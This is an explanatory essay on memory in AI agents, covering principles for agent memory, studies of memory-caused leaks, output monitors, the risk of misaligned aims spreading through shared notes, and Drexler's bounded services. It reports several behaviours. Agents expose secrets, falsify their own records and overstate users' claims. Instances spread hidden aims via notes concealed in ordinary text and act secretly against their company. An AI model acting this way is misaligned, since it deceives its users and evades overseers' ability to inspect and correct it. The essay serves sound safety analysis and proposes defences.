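DeChant proposes four principles for agent memory: people should be able to interpret an agent's memories, users should be able to add and delete them, the memories should be detachable from the rest of the system, and the agent should not be able to edit them. Agents such as OpenClaw are a useful test of these principles because they write and revise their own notes in plain text files.

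Plain text is easy to interpret, but reading each note separately may not reveal a danger. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave agents on OpenClaw and a similar platform, SecLaw, 20 routine programming requests. For each request, the agent's memory contained its own note of an unsafe way to do the work. The researchers then added up to 20,000 tokens of harmless, unrelated notes and checked whether the agent exposed passwords they had planted in its files.

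Exposure became more common in all seven combinations of model and platform as the harmless notes accumulated. With GPT-5.4, it levelled off at 10% on OpenClaw and reached 30% on SecLaw. No agent flagged the problem. A careful reader might have caught the unsafe note, but would have had no reason to object to the others.

A user can easily add or delete a line in a text file. DeChant would also let users add episodes the agent never experienced, including examples of what to avoid. Deleting a line is less reliable once the agent has copied it elsewhere, as it did with the guarantor's address.

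Text files are also detachable. An investigator can remove the folder, run the same model without it, and compare the agent's behaviour with and without its memory. The comparison is harder if the agent has left notes among the documents it works on.

Self-written notes break the fourth principle. DeChant worries that an agent rewarded for its reported performance might change its record instead of doing better work. But protecting notes from later edits doesn't ensure they were accurate when written. Mao and colleagues found that agents often overstated a user's claim when saving it. A strict ban on editing would also stop the warehouse agent from correcting "New roof in 2024" after reading the seller's log.

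The firm would get most of the benefit by keeping a protected log alongside editable working notes. Applying DeChant's principle to the log would protect the evidence, and the agent could still correct its mistakes in the notes.

### Can software check a rich memory?

Al-Tawaha and colleagues also tested office assistants with eight kinds of memory, in a simulated medical practice, a simulated university registry and real mailboxes from the energy company Enron. Nobody attacked the assistants. In one example, a memory system summarised severance payments of £15,000 and £25,000 to two employees as a range for European staff. The assistant then told a third employee, "You will receive £20,000."

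Counting failures over time would have been misleading. In one Enron mailbox, failures rose even for an assistant without memory, because the company was approaching collapse and its emails were becoming more sensitive. The researchers therefore froze the memory at different sizes and gave each copy the same 40 requests. They attributed a failure to memory only if the same model answered safely without memory and they could trace the unsafe content to a stored entry.

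In the two simulated settings, the failure rate reached 30% to 50% for systems that searched widely through old material, but often stayed between 10% and 20% for one that favoured recent messages. These rates don't show how common such failures are in ordinary use, because the researchers chose requests that had caused trouble in a pilot. The measure also excludes cases in which memory made an unsafe answer safe, although a separate comparison of all failures found more with memory.

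The researchers then built a monitor that examines the search results before the model answers. It caught 97% of the failures in the medical practice and 98% in the registry. Its published average scores imply that roughly half of its warnings were false. False warnings matter little if the assistant just answers without the flagged entry, but they would waste a lot of time if a person had to review every one.

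Checks on the store have their own weaknesses. Lam and colleagues propose estimating drift by comparing an embedding of the current memory with an embedding of a trusted record. This might detect a summary whose subject had changed, but it could easily miss a date change from 28 August to 14 August, because that barely affects the embedding.

### Values that spread through shared memory

Memory might also change what an agent is trying to do. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* describes a scenario in which a company's AI instances share a long-term memory. Most instances work as intended, but occasionally one objects to how the company treats AI systems and writes a prominent note to influence later instances. Those instances adopt the objection and add their own notes, until it becomes a lasting aim strong enough to motivate secret action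 against the company.

Redwood, a non-profit that researches AI risks, argues that long-term aims are more likely to spread than short-term ones. An instance with a long-term aim has a reason to recruit its successors to that aim, while one that cares only about its current task has little reason to influence them. Tests before release might miss the problem, because the aim is still rare at that point and testers can't reproduce months of accumulated notes.

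The argument depends on how many later runs each note leads, on average, to adopt the aim and write a similar note. In a simple model where this number, *R*, stays constant, one initial note leads to about *R*ⁿ new notes in round *n*. If *R* is 2, the tenth round produces 1,024 notes. If *R* is 0.5, the chain soon dies out, with an average of two notes in total, including the first.

For *R* to exceed 1, many runs must read the shared memory, the notes must change what those runs aim for, and the notes must survive long enough to have this effect. People must also overlook the notes, perhaps because the memory consists of numbers or because an instance hides a message in ordinary text. Some instance must also acquire the aim first.

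Some evidence, such as the experiment by Das and colleagues with deliberately misaligned agents, suggests that behaviour can pass from one run to another. *Towards deployment time misalignment continuation evals* reports preliminary results in which leading models sometimes continued misbehaviour already under way in their context. Neither result shows an aim arising by itself and then spreading.

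In its original post, Redwood Research called the risk of misalignment spreading during deployment "currently speculative". In May 2026, Redwood's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* described it as the most plausible near-term route to a model that consistently works against its developers. The post still considered this "quite unlikely right now", because current models are too unreliable and too poor at stealth and long-term planning. It cites a period when xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on X. This suggests that a trait can spread through text that later runs read, but not that Grok had a long-term aim or was trying to spread one.

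Several of Redwood's proposed remedies would lower *R*. A company could divide its memory into independent stores, run some instances without memory, or clear the stores periodically. It could also keep memories in readable text, though Redwood warns that this may perform worse than other formats.

### Bounded services and open-ended agents

Before companies sold agents built on language models, Drexler proposed *comprehensive AI services*, a large collection of systems that each perform a task and can together do whatever a general agent could. This was an alternative to the single agent with its own goals that researchers at the time often pictured. EA Global's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), a transcript of an earlier talk by Drexler, describes AI services as doing what somebody wants "in bounded time with bounded resources".

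His report lists four things to bound: a system's purpose, scope of action, resources and permissible side effects. A system whose goal ends with the task has less reason to gather resources or avoid shutdown. It can still have broad knowledge. A translation system, for example, may need to know some chemistry to translate a textbook, but that doesn't widen its task.

Drexler also separates learning from doing the work. Many deployed copies can send their experience to a central process that improves the next version, so no single copy has to accumulate it. His report is therefore a weaker argument for forgetting than it first appears. If the central process trains a new model, what the copies learned persists in the model's weights instead of in an agent's notes, and users can't read or delete it there. But developers can test the new version before anyone relies on it.

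Drexler acknowledged that AI services would bring "ample risks", including making dangerous agents easier to build. *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), written after conversations with him, called his ideas important but doubted many of his conclusions. *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, which is more sympathetic, notes that he says little about situations where people would want agents. Companies now sell agents for many such situations.

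But a bounded task can last much longer than a single run. The warehouse purchase has a purpose, a folder, a list of permitted recipients and an end date. The firm could apply Drexler's limits to the purchase and still let the agent keep its memory for a month.

Shkolnikov's agents would have no such end date. To test whether a useful drive can develop without a specified goal, he simulated a simple organism with a 20-parameter controller. Controllers lasted longer near food and so left more copies. In one test, the share of time spent near food rose from 3% to between 68% and 86%. When Shkolnikov reversed the food sensors, a frozen controller steered the wrong way, but a population that could still adapt learned the new arrangement.

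In another test, the population exploited the simulation's physics by constantly pushing backward, although steering by its sensors would have worked better. Shkolnikov concedes that persistence can preserve unintended behaviour and corrupted state as well as useful habits. He hasn't tested the drive with a language model, so the experiment gives the law firm little reason to want an open-ended agent.

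### When continuity moves out of sight

Removing an agent's memory tool may not stop information from carrying over. Redwood counts shared code and workplace chat as possible forms of long-term memory. Shkolnikov describes agents that influence one another without exchanging messages, when one changes a file or database and another responds to the change. Das and colleagues found that files could carry goals between agents that had no memory tool.

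A platform can keep a continuing record even when each of its agents exists for only a single request. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a specification for reporting what agents are doing, recommends that a lasting component, such as the hosting platform, report on behalf of these short-lived agents under a shared identifier.

The best argument against a blanket ban on memory is that a notes file is easier to inspect than the other places information can persist. If the warehouse agent has a notes file, the lawyer knows to look there for "New roof in 2024". Without one, the agent might still pick up the claim from an old draft letter or a comment in a spreadsheet, which would be harder for her to check. Changes to the agent's weights would be even harder for her to inspect.

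However, giving an agent a notes file doesn't stop it from storing information elsewhere. The experiment by Das and colleagues doesn't show that agents with a memory tool leave less in their files. The firm should therefore control where the agent can write, whether or not it has a memory tool.

### Matching continuity to the work

Much of the disagreement is about how much a task gains from continuity, whether anyone will read the memory, and how reliably people can clear it. The answers differ greatly between uses.

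| | One-off coding job | Personal assistant | Shared company agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of continuity | High until the job ends, then close to zero | High for years | High, but each team needs different information |
| Likely reader | The developer who reviews the code | The user, who can recognise many errors | Nobody for most entries |
| Ease of clearing | Easy, apart from traces in the code | Fairly easy, apart from copies in calendars and messages | Hard, because other people's work depends on the entries |

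A short-lived agent suits a coding job such as converting 50 old scripts to a new programming language. If the work needs several runs, the agent can keep handoff notes in its working folder, and the developer can delete the folder when she accepts the code. She should also check the code for leftover instructions or passwords. If she used the agent on one project for months, storing the project's conventions would make more sense.

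Memory that the user can read and control suits personal assistants best. If an assistant saved five entries a day and each took 20 seconds to check, the user would spend about 12 minutes a week checking them. Many people won't do this, so the assistant should also show an entry whenever it relies on one. Lam and colleagues warn that repeated summarising can turn a mild preference into a strong one. A user who once said he would rather avoid early flights would probably notice if his assistant refused to book one. He is less able to judge entries about his friends, who can't inspect the memory themselves.

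Having people read every entry is unrealistic for a shared company agent. If fifty employees each generated five entries a day, reading them would take 83 minutes a day, and no single reader would know whether all of them were true. This agent needs automatic checks, with people reviewing only the riskiest entries. Redwood's argument also applies most directly to this use, because many instances may read what one has written.

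The company can limit how far errors and aims spread by giving each team or project its own store, with an owner and an end date. Before clearing a store, the owner can move anything worth keeping into an official document. The law firm could do this for every purchase.
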